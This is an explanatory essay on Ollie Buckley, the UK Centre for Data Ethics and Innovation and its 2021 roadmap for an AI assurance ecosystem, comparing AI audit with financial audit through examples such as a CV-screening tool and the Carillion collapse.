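# Ollie Buckley and the case for an AI assurance ecosystem

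## Who is Ollie Buckley, and what has Buckley argued about trust in AI?

Ollie Buckley is a consultant on AI and technology policy and was the founding executive director of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the UK government set up in 2018 to advise it on governing data and artificial intelligence. In 2020 the CDEI began a programme on how people outside an AI company could check its systems and credibly tell others what they had found. This activity is usually called AI assurance.

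AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating evidence about whether people can trust an AI system. It is needed because some people know less about a system than others. The company that builds it knows, or can find out, what data went into it and how often it fails, while a buyer mostly sees the sales material and the outputs. A regulator may see less, and a citizen whose job application passes through the system may see nothing. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, described AI systems as opaque and warned that people often do not know when one is affecting them. It also objected that developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. People who cannot examine a system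 themselves therefore need someone with the skill to do it and no stake in the result. This is why much of the debate concerns third parties, meaning assessors independent of both the developer and the user.

Suppose an employer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants. Before using it, the employer might write an *impact assessment*, a structured forecast of the system's likely effects, for example on disabled applicants. The organisation running a system often does this itself, sometimes with outside advisers, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021). A *technical standard* is an agreed, published specification of requirements or methods, for example for measuring differences in ranking between men and women. In an *audit*, someone checks the software, or the employer's use of it, against stated criteria and reports the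 findings. *Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. *Accreditation* is a formal check that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial, which gives buyers a reason to believe the certifier.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, noted in *AI Assurance* that people sometimes use "assurance" and "audit" interchangeably. Assurance is the broader term, and an audit is one way to provide it.

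### From open data to data ethics

Buckley came to AI through open government. Buckley studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, according to *Oliver Buckley*, a profile from the Centre for Science and Policy, the Cambridge University body where Buckley was a policy fellow. An earlier profile from the centre also lists time as a strategy consultant at Monitor Group, advising foreign governments and large multinationals. In 2010 Buckley joined the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, as a senior policy adviser in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, working on social care and then on the "Big Society", the Cameron government's programme to encourage voluntary action.

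Buckley next worked on the international side of government transparency, while Britain held leading roles in the G8 and in the Open Government Partnership, a group of governments that make public commitments to openness. In December 2013 Buckley took charge of the Cabinet Office's Transparency Team. Two months later, *Transparency and Open data* (Buckley 2014) set out the team's plans to release good data, bring it to a wider audience and keep Britain's lead in the field. Most of the post lists work in hand, and its plans for data quality are the part closest to the later question of assurance. Buckley wanted to move towards service level agreements between government and the users of its most important datasets, covering the timeliness and quality of the data, and to put standard transparency clauses into central government contracts. One reader replied to report a broken link to a dataset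 on Cumbrian lake temperatures, and complained that a simple button for reporting such faults was taking months.

Six more posts followed on the same government blog. On 24 March 2015, in a post on "Open Data Champions" for the Government Digital Service, Buckley recalled that the transparency work had at first focused on getting data out of government and into citizens' hands. On 15 May 2015 Buckley opened nominations for that year's Open Government Awards, for people making government more open and accountable. Three others covered the civil service's silence before the 2015 election, Britain's second place behind Taiwan in an index of open data, and the fifth birthday of the Open Government Partnership. Buckley's last post, *Looking forward to Open Data Camp 2017*, previewed a gathering in Cardiff. All seven posts belong to a tradition of holding institutions accountable by publishing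 the information they hold. Publication leaves the checking to anyone with the time and skill, whereas assurance assigns it to a particular assessor.

By the time of the last post, Buckley was deputy director for policy and international work in the data group of the Government Digital Service, the unit that ran the government's digital reforms. The job included work on what the Centre for Science and Policy calls a new social contract between citizen and state on data. Buckley then moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport as deputy director for the Digital Charter and data ethics. The Charter was a programme to agree norms and rules for the online world, and the CDEI was a core part of it.

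At least some of the credit for designing the CDEI belongs to Cora Govett's team. The trade body techUK listed Govett, then deputy director for the Digital Charter, as a speaker at its 2018 digital ethics conference and said Govett's team had designed the CDEI and set it up. Buckley still had a departmental title in March 2019, when techUK invited its members to discuss the CDEI's first strategy with Buckley. Wired-Gov republished that notice as *The CDEI launches its first Strategy and Work Programme* (2019). By 2 July Buckley was speaking in public as executive director.

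### What the CDEI was for

The government announced the CDEI in the autumn budget of 2017 and consulted on it the following summer, drawing more than 100 responses. Its reply, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), set out three functions for the new body. The CDEI would look for gaps in governance and regulation that could hold back ethical and innovative uses of data and AI. It would agree and set out best practice, codes of conduct and standards. It would also advise ministers on specific policies or regulations. It would not be a regulator, and most respondents agreed with this. The government intended to establish it in law once an interim phase had shown which functions were useful.

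Respondents disagreed about whether the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) could serve both ethics and innovation. Some businesses feared it would focus too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry would struggle to challenge unethical practice. Ministers answered that the two aims supported each other, since clear ethical guidelines give firms the confidence to innovate, but they accepted that the CDEI should watch for conflicts of interest. In *Creating an environment for ethical innovation to thrive* (2020), the CDEI described itself as "an independent expert committee" whose recommendations might at times challenge government policy. It could reach its own conclusions, but the culture department sponsored it, and its chair had to agree each year's work programme with the secretary of state.

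Roger Taylor chaired the CDEI's board from July 2018 to July 2021. The CDEI formally launched at 11 Downing Street in March 2019. In *Reflections from Roger Taylor*, Taylor (2021) recalled that its brief was to make the UK a world leader in the safe and responsible adoption of AI. Its first large projects were reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithmic decisions. In a review of its first two years, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) reported that its staff had grown from 3 in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and its annual budget from £2.5 million in 2019/20 to £4.5 million in 2021/22. It had published 12 reports. In its bias review of November 2020, the CDEI had already pointed towards assurance by calling for industry standards and professional services to help organisations build and use algorithms fairly.

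### The City of London speech of July 2019

Buckley's one known public statement on AI is a speech to finance professionals in the City of London on 2 July 2019. Buckley spoke at the launch of a report on AI and financial firms' customers by the law firm Pinsent Masons and the industry body Innovate Finance. The journalist Ian Hall quoted the speech at some length in *UK data ethics chief warns of threat to public trust* (2019), published by Global Government Forum.

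Buckley's theme was that AI makes new things possible and so forces choices that nobody had to make before. For example, a bank might be able to use AI to identify gambling addicts from their online spending. Buckley asked whether the bank should do so and step in to protect them, whether it even had a responsibility to, or whether this would be "a gross infringement of personal privacy". Hall's account gives no answer, and the question is hard. A customer who is losing a month's wages in an evening might well benefit from a phone call or a block on payments. But the customer gave the bank that data in order to pay for things, and the bank could also use evidence of an addiction to refuse a loan.

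The second example was insurance. Buckley asked whether, and in what circumstances, it is acceptable for better prediction to lower premiums for some people but make them unaffordable for others. An insurer might, for instance, have 100 customers, of whom 90 will cost it £100 each on average and 10 will cost £1,100 each. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone about £200 to cover its claims. If it can, it will charge the 90 customers £100 each and the other ten £1,100 each. Total claims stay the same and most customers pay half as much, but the ten who most need cover may no longer be able to afford it.

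Neither system in these examples is faulty. The insurer's model causes the difficulty because it predicts well, so confirming its accuracy would not answer Buckley's question. An auditor has no criteria to check against until somebody decides how far prices may differ, or what a bank may infer about its customers. The examples therefore make a better case for rules than for testing, and Buckley went on to discuss rules.

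Buckley said the answers mattered because of trust. "Trust is the lifeblood of financial services, and it's a fragile thing," Buckley told the audience, adding that Britain would need public trust to get the full benefits of AI. Success would depend on how AI affected citizens, in health, transport, retail and recruitment as much as in finance. Buckley saw a problem if people came to suspect that the technologies were "working against them, instead of for them".

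In the reported remarks, Buckley offered no evidence that distrust holds back adoption, and later experience counts against the simplest form of the claim, that people won't adopt AI without trust. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes adoption as outpacing trust and cites a 2025 survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years. Expectations about society are not quite the same as trust in a given system, but the result suggests that people will take up a technology whose wider effects they doubt. Buckley's wording was more careful, since the claim concerned the *full* benefits of AI. That claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe the uses that distrust prevented.

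The claim is most plausible where people can refuse to use a system. The NHS contact-tracing app, on which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised during the pandemic, depended on people choosing to install it, and more than 20 million did, according to the CDEI. A job applicant has no such choice about an employer's ranking software, so distrust may not affect its adoption but may later lead to complaints, lawsuits or political pressure. Trust by itself is also a poor target, since people can trust a bad system and distrust a good one. Evidence about a system is supposed to help people match their trust to its quality.

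Finally, Buckley said that the CDEI rested on a belief that the UK could excel at good governance, and that the country had become a global financial centre "in no small part thanks to our regulation". Buckley argued that the UK now had an opportunity to extend that kind of governance to AI in financial services and to "set the rules of the road" for other countries. Buckley seems to reason that dependable rules attract business, and that what worked for finance could work for AI.

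This argument has two difficulties. Britain's record in financial regulation includes the 2008 crisis, after which Parliament abolished the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator. Financial regulators can also license and fine firms, while the CDEI could only give advice. In 2026, seven years after the speech, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating AI regulation. This finding does not refute Buckley's argument, which described an opportunity, specifically in finance, but it does show how much of the rule-making remained undone.

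Buckley's comparison, as reported, is with financial regulation, not financial audit. A financial regulator is a public authority that makes and enforces rules, while an auditor is usually a private firm that checks a company's accounts against rules others have written and reports its findings. Someone could therefore accept everything Buckley said in the City and still doubt that private firms could audit AI systems well.

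### Other people's words, and Buckley's departure

Buckley's known public record consists of seven blog posts on open data and open government and one reported speech on AI. None of these deals with AI assurance, financial audit or model evaluation (testing what an AI model can do and how it behaves). The accountancy comparison appears instead in Taylor's foreword to the 2021 review by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Taylor called assurance "a common feature of mature markets from accountancy to cyber security" and argued that it would raise confidence in adopting AI and help keep systems within the law. Taylor was also the only witness when MPs took evidence for the Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). Buckley may have shaped or shared these views, as an executive director often would, but no dated source shows it.

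It is unclear when Buckley left the CDEI. The newspaper City AM reported in *Government's data ethics centre poaches CBI digital director as new lead* that Felicity Burch, of the employers' group the Confederation of British Industry, would be executive director from August 2021. The report didn't mention Buckley. In *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK*, published on 10 September 2021, Burch wrote of "my team at the CDEI" and listed a roadmap for AI assurance among the projects still under way. Burch also restated the argument from trust in more detail, writing that without trust, consumers use new technology less and share less of the data needed to build it, and organisations invest less. The CDEI published the roadmap, the main report of its assurance programme, that December under Burch. The programme had started in 2020, so it probably began under Buckley.

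## How was the assurance ecosystem meant to work?

When the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) began its assurance programme in 2020, it wanted to find out whether other industries' methods of checking would work for AI. Its staff reviewed practice in finance, health and safety, and construction, and researchers at University College London ran four pilots on AI systems in industry. The CDEI then set out its thinking in three blog posts on 15, 16 and 17 April 2021. In the first, Ghazi Ahamat, Madeleine Chang and Christopher Thomas reported conflicting ideas about what assurance requires in practice, made worse by people using the same word for different activities.

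Their main example was "audit". In business, an auditor checks a company's records against rules. In research on discrimination, an audit means feeding inputs into a process and observing the outputs. A researcher might send an employer two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the responses. A vendor who advertises "audited" hiring software could mean either, so a buyer may misunderstand what was checked.

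Ahamat, Chang and Thomas compared the system they wanted with the one behind a supermarket ready meal. The customer relies on food safety standards, and the supermarket relies on quality management at the factory and on agricultural standards. Similarly, an employer who buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool depends on people further up the supply chain, including whoever chose the training data. The comparison makes AI assurance look slightly more developed than it was, because food laboratories have agreed tests for contamination and there was no agreed way to test a hiring tool for unfairness.

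The next post, the CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), divided the people who need assurance into six groups: policymakers, regulators, executives who buy or deploy AI, developers, frontline users and the individuals affected. A regulator wants to confirm that a system complies with the rules. An executive has to decide whether to buy it, and then needs evidence to show the board. A rejected job applicant needs to understand enough to exercise their legal rights, and a technical report written for the regulator probably won't help.

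Some of these interests conflict. Developers and executives may both want a fair system, but each would prefer the other to be responsible for it. The developer can say it only makes a tool, which the buyer must use properly, while the buyer can say the developer must make it work. The CDEI thought both might be responsible and that regulators had not yet given the guidance needed to settle this.

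### Compliance assurance and risk assurance

Chang and Thomas also helped write the last of the April posts, the CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), which proposed resolving the confusion by distinguishing compliance assurance from risk assurance. *Compliance assurance* compares a system with an existing standard. Its methods include business audits, certification and formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. *Risk assurance* is an open-ended examination of how a system works and what harm it could do. Its methods include impact assessments, bias audits (the CDEI's name for the paired-CV kind) and red teaming, in which people deliberately look for a system's weaknesses.

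Compliance assurance relies on outsiders to set the standard and do the checking, which makes results consistent but takes little account of local detail. Risk assurance relies on the judgement of someone who knows the setting, often an executive at the organisation using the system. The CDEI therefore suggested using compliance checks for basic quality and safety problems that recur everywhere, and impact assessments for problems specific to one use. It thought people were confusing the two, for instance by using impact assessments to prove compliance, which made the assessments long and burdensome.

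The scheme is weakest on independence. The CDEI held that third parties are essential to compliance assurance but optional in risk assurance, where they mainly contribute expertise. An organisation may therefore judge itself on exactly those questions that no standard settles. To address this, the CDEI proposed that an outside body should afterwards test the internal work using compliance methods. But those methods need a standard, and these questions fall under risk assurance because they lack one.

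The European Commission's draft AI Act sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. Before sale, an outside body would have to assess high-risk systems that served as safety components in products such as cars and medical devices. Developers would themselves assess most stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields from education to law enforcement. In *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act highlights the need* (2021), the CDEI judged this self-assessment closer to risk assurance, because a developer would have to decide, for example, whether its training data were "sufficiently representative". The draft combined such vague requirements with fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, and the CDEI feared that small firms would suffer most.

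The distinction has also proved useful inside large companies. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), which draws lessons from the biopharmaceutical industry, points out that a multinational often cannot audit every branch against the same rules, because laws differ between countries and sectors. The company can still ask every branch the same open questions about risk and let local managers justify their answers.

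### An invented example: the CV-screening tool

In an invented example, an employer buys a CV-screening tool and tries it on 200 male and 200 female applicants. The tool selects 84 of the men (42%) and 60 of the women (30%). Women's selection rate is therefore 0.71 times men's. The purchase contract requires a ratio of at least 0.8, a benchmark familiar from American employment guidance, though British equality law sets no minimum ratio.

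A compliance check can establish whether the tool meets the contract. The assessor confirms who the applicants were, counts those selected, does the division and reports that the tool fails. Any competent assessor should reach the same answer. The assessor can also check whether chance could explain the result. If the tool favoured neither sex, a gap this wide would appear in only about one trial in 80.

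The check doesn't show why the gap exists, and passing it wouldn't prove that the tool is fair. The vendor could meet the contract without selecting any more women, by adjusting the tool to reject nine more men. The tool would then select 75 men, or 37.5%, and 30 divided by 37.5 is exactly 0.8.

A different measure could also give a different verdict. Suppose experienced recruiters read all 400 CVs and consider 105 of the men and 75 of the women qualified, including everyone the tool selected. The tool has then selected 80% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women, which looks even-handed. Calculation alone can't settle which measure to use. The CDEI wanted standards bodies to agree on a small number of well-defined ways to measure bias, and to leave regulators, industry bodies or individual buyers to set the acceptable level. It doubted that any single idea of fairness would be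 accepted everywhere.

Risk assurance addresses questions that the ratio can't answer. An assessor might ask what the recruiters meant by "qualified", because if they marked people down for career breaks, the equal 80% figures could hide a bias against mothers. The assessor could also submit identical CVs under men's and women's names to see whether the name alone changes the tool's output. An impact assessment would also cover disabled applicants, who are left out of the contract's test, and consider whether a person should review the rejected CVs. The assessor might well calculate the 0.71 figure too, but it becomes part of a compliance check only when there is an agreed threshold to compare it with. The boundary between the two kinds of assurance therefore depends more on the criteria than on the technique.

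If the vendor improved the tool, an independent body could certify that it met a published standard. Other employers could then rely on the certificate instead of repeating the test, but they would need to know what it covered. If it covered only the vendor's management procedures, the tool could still have a ratio of 0.71. Even a certificate for the ratio would describe only the applicants in the test, and next year's may differ. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, would check the certifier through accreditation but would not judge the tool itself.

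### Who was to supply the evidence

On 8 December 2021 the CDEI published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, with a much longer extended version. Its aim was "justified trust", meaning that people trust a system and the system deserves it. To build this trust, someone has to find out whether the system is trustworthy and then explain the findings at a level the audience can use.

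The CDEI borrowed the basic arrangement from accounting. A responsible party, such as the developer, makes claims about a system. An assurance provider gathers evidence, compares it with suitable criteria and reaches a conclusion. An assurance user, such as the executive buying the system, relies on that conclusion. In the CV example, the vendor would have to give evidence to the employer, which would have to give it to regulators, its own board and the recruiters using the tool. The recruiters would then have to explain the tool to applicants. The CDEI's table of roles lists the contribution of affected people as "N/A".

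Each party in the chain is likely to see less evidence than the one before. The vendor has the test data, the employer has a report, and the applicant may get a paragraph on a website. The CDEI recognised the risk that organisations would offer explanations that soothe people without informing them. It also expected journalists and activists to scrutinise systems from outside the chain.

The right technique depends on how precisely someone can state the question. The CDEI arranged its techniques from impact assessment at the uncertain end to formal verification at the certain end. Impact assessment suits harms that nobody can yet observe. Canada's government, for example, requires its departments to complete a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation before they automate a decision. Formal verification can prove that software obeys a precise rule, but not that its decisions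 are fair. Performance testing, near the certain end, shows whether a system meets its specified requirements, but those requirements may themselves be wrong. According to the CDEI, most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than errors in coding or testing.

For this reason the CDEI wanted assessors to examine both a system's results and how it was built and run. Even in 2026, few of the many resources for evaluating AI covered both, according to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026).

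### The six areas for action

The CDEI found that the parts of an assurance ecosystem existed but did not fit together, and it named six areas that needed work.

| Area | Gap in 2021 | Proposed action | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Limited, and mostly about risks to reputation | Work out which risks they must answer for, and ask for evidence about them | Developers and organisations using AI |
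| Market | Young, fragmented and focused on developers' needs | Shape a market that makes up for missing skills and incentives | Government, regulators and private firms |
| Standards | Many competing efforts, often unsuitable for checking | Agree standards for measurement and for management systems | Standards bodies |
| Profession | No clear way to vouch for assessors | Develop routes to professional status | Existing professional and accreditation bodies |
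| Regulation | Promising work, but only by some regulators | Turn concerns into requirements that assessors can check | Regulators |
| Independent research | Weak links with industry | Give researchers room to find risks and develop techniques | Companies |

A company that buys assurance to protect its reputation can choose what to have checked. The CV vendor might commission a privacy audit and advertise the good result without having its selection rates checked. The CDEI called this "ethics washing" and thought that preventing it would take clear requirements across all the relevant risks, and someone to hold organisations to them. More demand for assurance would therefore not be enough without help from regulators.

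The CDEI doubted that buyers would trust developers to check their own products, given the developers' commercial interests. It wanted large professional services firms and small specialists to compete to provide assurance. Few individuals would have all the necessary skills, so it expected teams of data scientists, auditors and risk managers to do the work.

Standards were the most pressing need, because an assessor without one can offer only an opinion. The CDEI described existing AI "audits" as closer to advisory work for this reason. It distinguished standards that define terms, standards for an organisation's processes, standards for measurement, and performance standards that set a pass mark. It prioritised process and measurement standards because people would struggle to agree on pass marks. It cited early sustainability certificates as a precedent, since they covered farming practices,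 which were easier to observe than farming's effects on the environment. This was a practical way to start, but a company can follow good procedures and still produce a harmful system.

The CDEI thought it was too early to choose a model for the profession. It suggested accrediting particular certification schemes first, since accrediting whole firms would require agreement on good practice across many kinds of assurance. It also promised to convene a forum including UKAS, the British Computer Society and the accountants' institute ICAEW.

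The model for researchers was cyber security, where companies give outsiders a way to report flaws and sometimes pay them a bounty. The CDEI pointed to Joy Buolamwini's research at MIT, which helped uncover racial and gender bias in AI services from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. It expected access to be a serious obstacle for independent assessors, because companies might refuse to expose trade secrets. Privacy could also be an obstacle, since nobody can calculate the ratio in the CV example unless the employer has recorded the applicants' sex.

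These tasks depended on one another. Certifiers needed standards, accreditation bodies needed certification schemes to accredit, and buyers needed regulators to tell them what to ask for. As an advisory body, the CDEI could bring these organisations together but could not make any of them act.

### A complement to regulation

Chris Philp, then technology minister, described assurance in the roadmap's foreword as a "market-based complement to more formal regulation". Regulators would set the rules, and assurance providers would produce reliable information about whether organisations were following them. The CDEI argued that this would let regulators spend their limited resources on high-risk, contentious or novel cases while the market dealt with ordinary good practice. Regulators would still carry out some inspections themselves, as the Information Commissioner's Office already did for data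 protection. Where the law set no requirements, assessors could check a system against an industry code or the organisation's own stated values.

This division of labour needs rules that are specific enough to check. The CDEI listed a lasting tension between regulators, who may want precise requirements, and ministers, who prefer not to set them because it is too early or because they think some questions of fairness lie beyond the state's role. In the CV example, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination but gives no ratio, so the assessor had to take the 0.8 from a private contract. If government leaves such thresholds to the market, buyers and vendors will negotiate them without the applicants.

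The CDEI did not expect even a mature system to be foolproof. It cited Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to give false emissions figures in tests, and the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis.

### Why the CDEI expected a large industry

The CDEI hoped that Britain would have a thriving assurance ecosystem within five years, by the end of 2026, and thought the industry could be worth billions of pounds. It expected assurance to bring in revenue and exports, building on Britain's strength in legal and professional services, and to speed up the adoption of AI elsewhere. It supported the claim about adoption with its own survey, in which over a fifth of the organisations planning to introduce AI named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. This is modest support, since most did not name that barrier,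 and for those that did, clearer law might help more than an auditor could.

Its estimate of the industry's size was based on a comparison with cyber security, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in Britain in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. In a post published with the roadmap, *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021), Thomas and two co-authors predicted that AI assurance would create thousands of jobs "in a similar way". The extended roadmap added a closer comparison, with data assurance. Research for the Open Data Institute had counted 890 firms offering it in Britain, with 30,000 staff, and 58% of the firms had incorporated within the previous ten years.

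The cyber security figures show that a large industry can grow around a digital risk, but they are a poor guide to the size of an AI assurance industry. They cover the whole cyber security sector, including firms that sell protective software and respond to attacks. The CDEI's press release, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes world first roadmap*, obscured this by referring to a "£4 billion cyber assurance industry". Companies also have a stronger reason to pay for cyber security, because they may lose their own money and data if they neglect it. When a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, much of the loss falls on the applicant, and the employer may never find out.

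The forecast also suited the government's plans for growth. Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, advised readers to see the roadmap as part of the government's wider industrial and legislative agenda. They had a stake in it, since they all worked at Holistic AI, which sells AI risk assessments and which the CDEI had used as an example in the extended roadmap.

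## Does the comparison with financial audit hold?

The CDEI took the basic roles in its assurance ecosystem from accounting, and Taylor named accountancy as a mature market that already had assurance. Buckley had drawn his comparison with financial regulation. Whether AI assurance can gain the credibility of accounting depends on why people believe audited accounts.

### Why people rely on audited accounts

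Someone who buys shares in a large company can't inspect its books. The directors can, but their pay and jobs may depend on the results, so they have a reason to make the results look better than they are. An auditor examines the books on the shareholders' behalf and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair.

That opinion would be worth little without the institutions around it. UK company law requires most large and medium-sized companies to have an audit every year, so they can't skip it when they have something to hide. Accounting standards specify how to record a sale, a debt or an expected loss, so auditors can check the accounts against them. Separate standards govern the audit itself. Auditors need a professional qualification, and clients can sue them for negligence. A public regulator inspects samples of their audits and can punish them for bad ones.

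AI assurance would therefore need agreed criteria, a reason for companies to submit to checks, and competent assessors who have the access they need and something to lose if they get it wrong. Somebody would have to check the assessors too. The AI system would also have to stay the same long enough for the findings to be useful. Accountants meet this condition easily because last year's transactions have already happened.

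### What went wrong at Carillion

Britain had all of these institutions when Carillion, a construction and services company with many public contracts, collapsed in January 2018. KPMG had audited it for 19 years and earned £29 million in fees. The House of Commons' Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and Work and Pensions Committees (2018) reported that KPMG never qualified its opinion in that time, meaning it never formally recorded a reservation about the accounts. KPMG signed off the 2016 accounts on 1 March 2017. By September Carillion had announced provisions of £1.045 billion, mainly for expected losses on its contracts.

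The Financial Reporting Council, the UK audit regulator, found in *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) that KPMG had failed to respond to numerous signs that Carillion's core operations were losing money. KPMG's auditors accepted management's estimates even where these looked unreasonable, and in the 2016 audit they finished some procedures more than six weeks after the date on the signed report. The regulator fined KPMG £21 million after discounts for co-operation. It also fined the partner in charge of the 2014 to 2016 audits £350,000 and excluded him from the accountants' institute ICAEW for ten years. KPMG had separately settled a £1.3 billion negligence lawsuit, according to Bloomberg News' *KPMG U.K. Fined a Record £21 Million Over Carillion Audit Scandal* (2023).

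These fines came more than five years after the collapse. The Financial Reporting Council also pointed to Carillion's great importance as a client to KPMG and to key members of the audit team as a cause, because it put their objectivity at risk. Fines don't remove this cause, since a company pays its own auditor and an auditor who is too awkward may lose the work.

Four firms dominate the audit market, so a large company that wants a tougher auditor has few to choose from. Two official competition inquiries had examined the market before Carillion failed. Rules introduced in 2014 required the 350 largest listed companies to invite bids for their audit at least every ten years and replace the auditor after 20, but the rules did not loosen the four firms' hold, according to *Professional advisors*, a commentary on the MPs' report by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Ministers later promised a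 bill to replace the Financial Reporting Council with a new regulator with more powers, as AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* recounts. They dropped it in January 2026, saying the changes would cost large companies too much, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026).

Accountants also complain of an "expectation gap". Many people think a clean audit means a healthy company, but an auditor only gives an opinion on the accounts. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can owe more than it owns and still have accurate accounts. The gap does not excuse KPMG, which failed at the narrower task of auditing the accounts. It matters for AI because buyers may have even less idea of what an assessor has promised them.

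Financial audit is therefore a lower bar than its reputation suggests. AI assurance could match it and still miss the next Carillion.

### Checking against what?

The two fields differ most in their criteria. An accountant can look up how to treat a lease, but an AI assessor can't look up how fair a hiring tool must be or how safe a chatbot must be. In the CV-screening example, the same tool passed on one reasonable measure and failed on another. Two competent assessors may therefore disagree without either being mistaken, and a vendor can pick the assessor whose method suits it.

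Accounting is less exact than this contrast implies. Many of KPMG's failings concerned Carillion's contracts, where the accounts depended on management's estimates. Accounting standards limit such judgements, but they took decades to write, and AI lacks comparable standards partly because it is young. More time won't necessarily produce agreement on a fairness test, though, because an employer, a vendor and a rejected applicant may want quite different things from it, whereas investors mostly want the same thing from a set of accounts.

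Existing law can sometimes supply the missing criterion. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) suggest replacing the question "Is there bias?" with a narrower one, such as whether an advertising platform breaks particular provisions of the US Fair Housing Act. This works best in fields such as housing and employment, where legislators and courts have already argued over what counts as discrimination, and it helps less with a general-purpose chatbot.

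Another option is to set standards for how developers work, as the CDEI proposed. Kim and colleagues built an assurance method of this kind, with interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities and a rubric for judging each stage of a system's life. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They did not try to prove that better procedures cause better outcomes. Until somebody does, a process standard can make assessments more consistent, but buyers must partly assume that the resulting systems are safer.

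Precise standards also have drawbacks. Manheim and colleagues warn that if a rule caps a bias score and compliance costs money, developers will let the score rise as close to the cap as they can. Raji and colleagues cite accounting research in which very detailed standards encouraged auditors to tick boxes. AI assurance will probably have to combine firm rules with professional judgement, roughly as accounting does.

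### Systems that change, and uses nobody checked

A developer can alter a model the day after an assessor approves it. Manheim and colleagues recount that, in under a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images. A standard written for the original product would not have covered much of the later one. A model can also become riskier without changing. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which used several copies of a model to pursue plans with many steps. Until then, many people had assumed that systems that only produced text couldn't carry out long projects.

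The obvious remedy is to repeat the assessment, as financial auditors do every year. According to Raji and colleagues, it took recurring audits to reveal that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop. A yearly check is slow for software that changes monthly. An assessor could tie each finding to a named version of the model, so that the finding lapses when the vendor changes the model. The assessor could also examine how the vendor tests its updates, much as financial auditors examine a company's internal controls as well as its figures.

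Context is harder to handle because a set of accounts describes one company, while a hospital, a bank and a games studio may all use the same model. Manheim and colleagues say a model that designs physical objects needs stricter checks for dental implants than for car parts. They would examine the model, the organisation behind it and each application separately, with rules suited to the sector. Accounting is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since thousands of companies use the same bookkeeping software and each still gets its own audit. But a company's audit covers its whole business, while an employer with a dozen AI tools might need a dozen assessments, which small employers would struggle to pay for.

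### Access and independence

An auditor needs to see a company's books to audit them. Raji and colleagues compared 13 American audit systems, in fields from nursing homes to organic food, and found that every one gave the auditor some way to see confidential information. They consider the lack of such access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, the review covered the documentation for just one of its assessments and didn't independently evaluate its data or models. People without a contract have even less access, and researchers at New York University who were studying Facebook's advertising algorithm received a cease-and-desist order.

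There are workable compromises between assessors' need for access and AI companies' concern for their trade secrets. Companies that open their books to accountants have trade secrets too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology measures the accuracy of facial recognition systems through a special interface, so the companies don't have to hand over their models. This is enough for testing outputs, but an assessor who wants to know what data went into a system needs more access. Manheim and colleagues would let assessors work inside a developer under a confidentiality agreement, provided that the agreement is public, so that readers know what the assessor may not tell them.

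Access doesn't help much if the assessor would rather not find problems. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Pymetrics, another vendor of AI hiring software, not only chose and paid its auditors but also helped frame the questions they would ask.

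Accountants are also chosen and paid by the companies they audit, so this conflict of interest can't by itself rule out AI assurance. But accountants are supervised. Raji and colleagues found that auditors needed accreditation in every third-party system they examined where the audited company chose and paid the auditor. There is decent evidence that supervision helps. Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron fraud, improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Training helps as well. Food safety inspectors who had seen the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a trial of training and peer review made them more consistent. The evidence for compulsory licensing and for rotating auditors is mixed.

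AI assessors had no comparable supervision in 2022. Britain has since begun work on giving them professional status, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now covers bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. Legal liability may take longer, because a court can hardly find an assessment negligent until there is some agreement on what a competent one involves.

### New York makes audits compulsory

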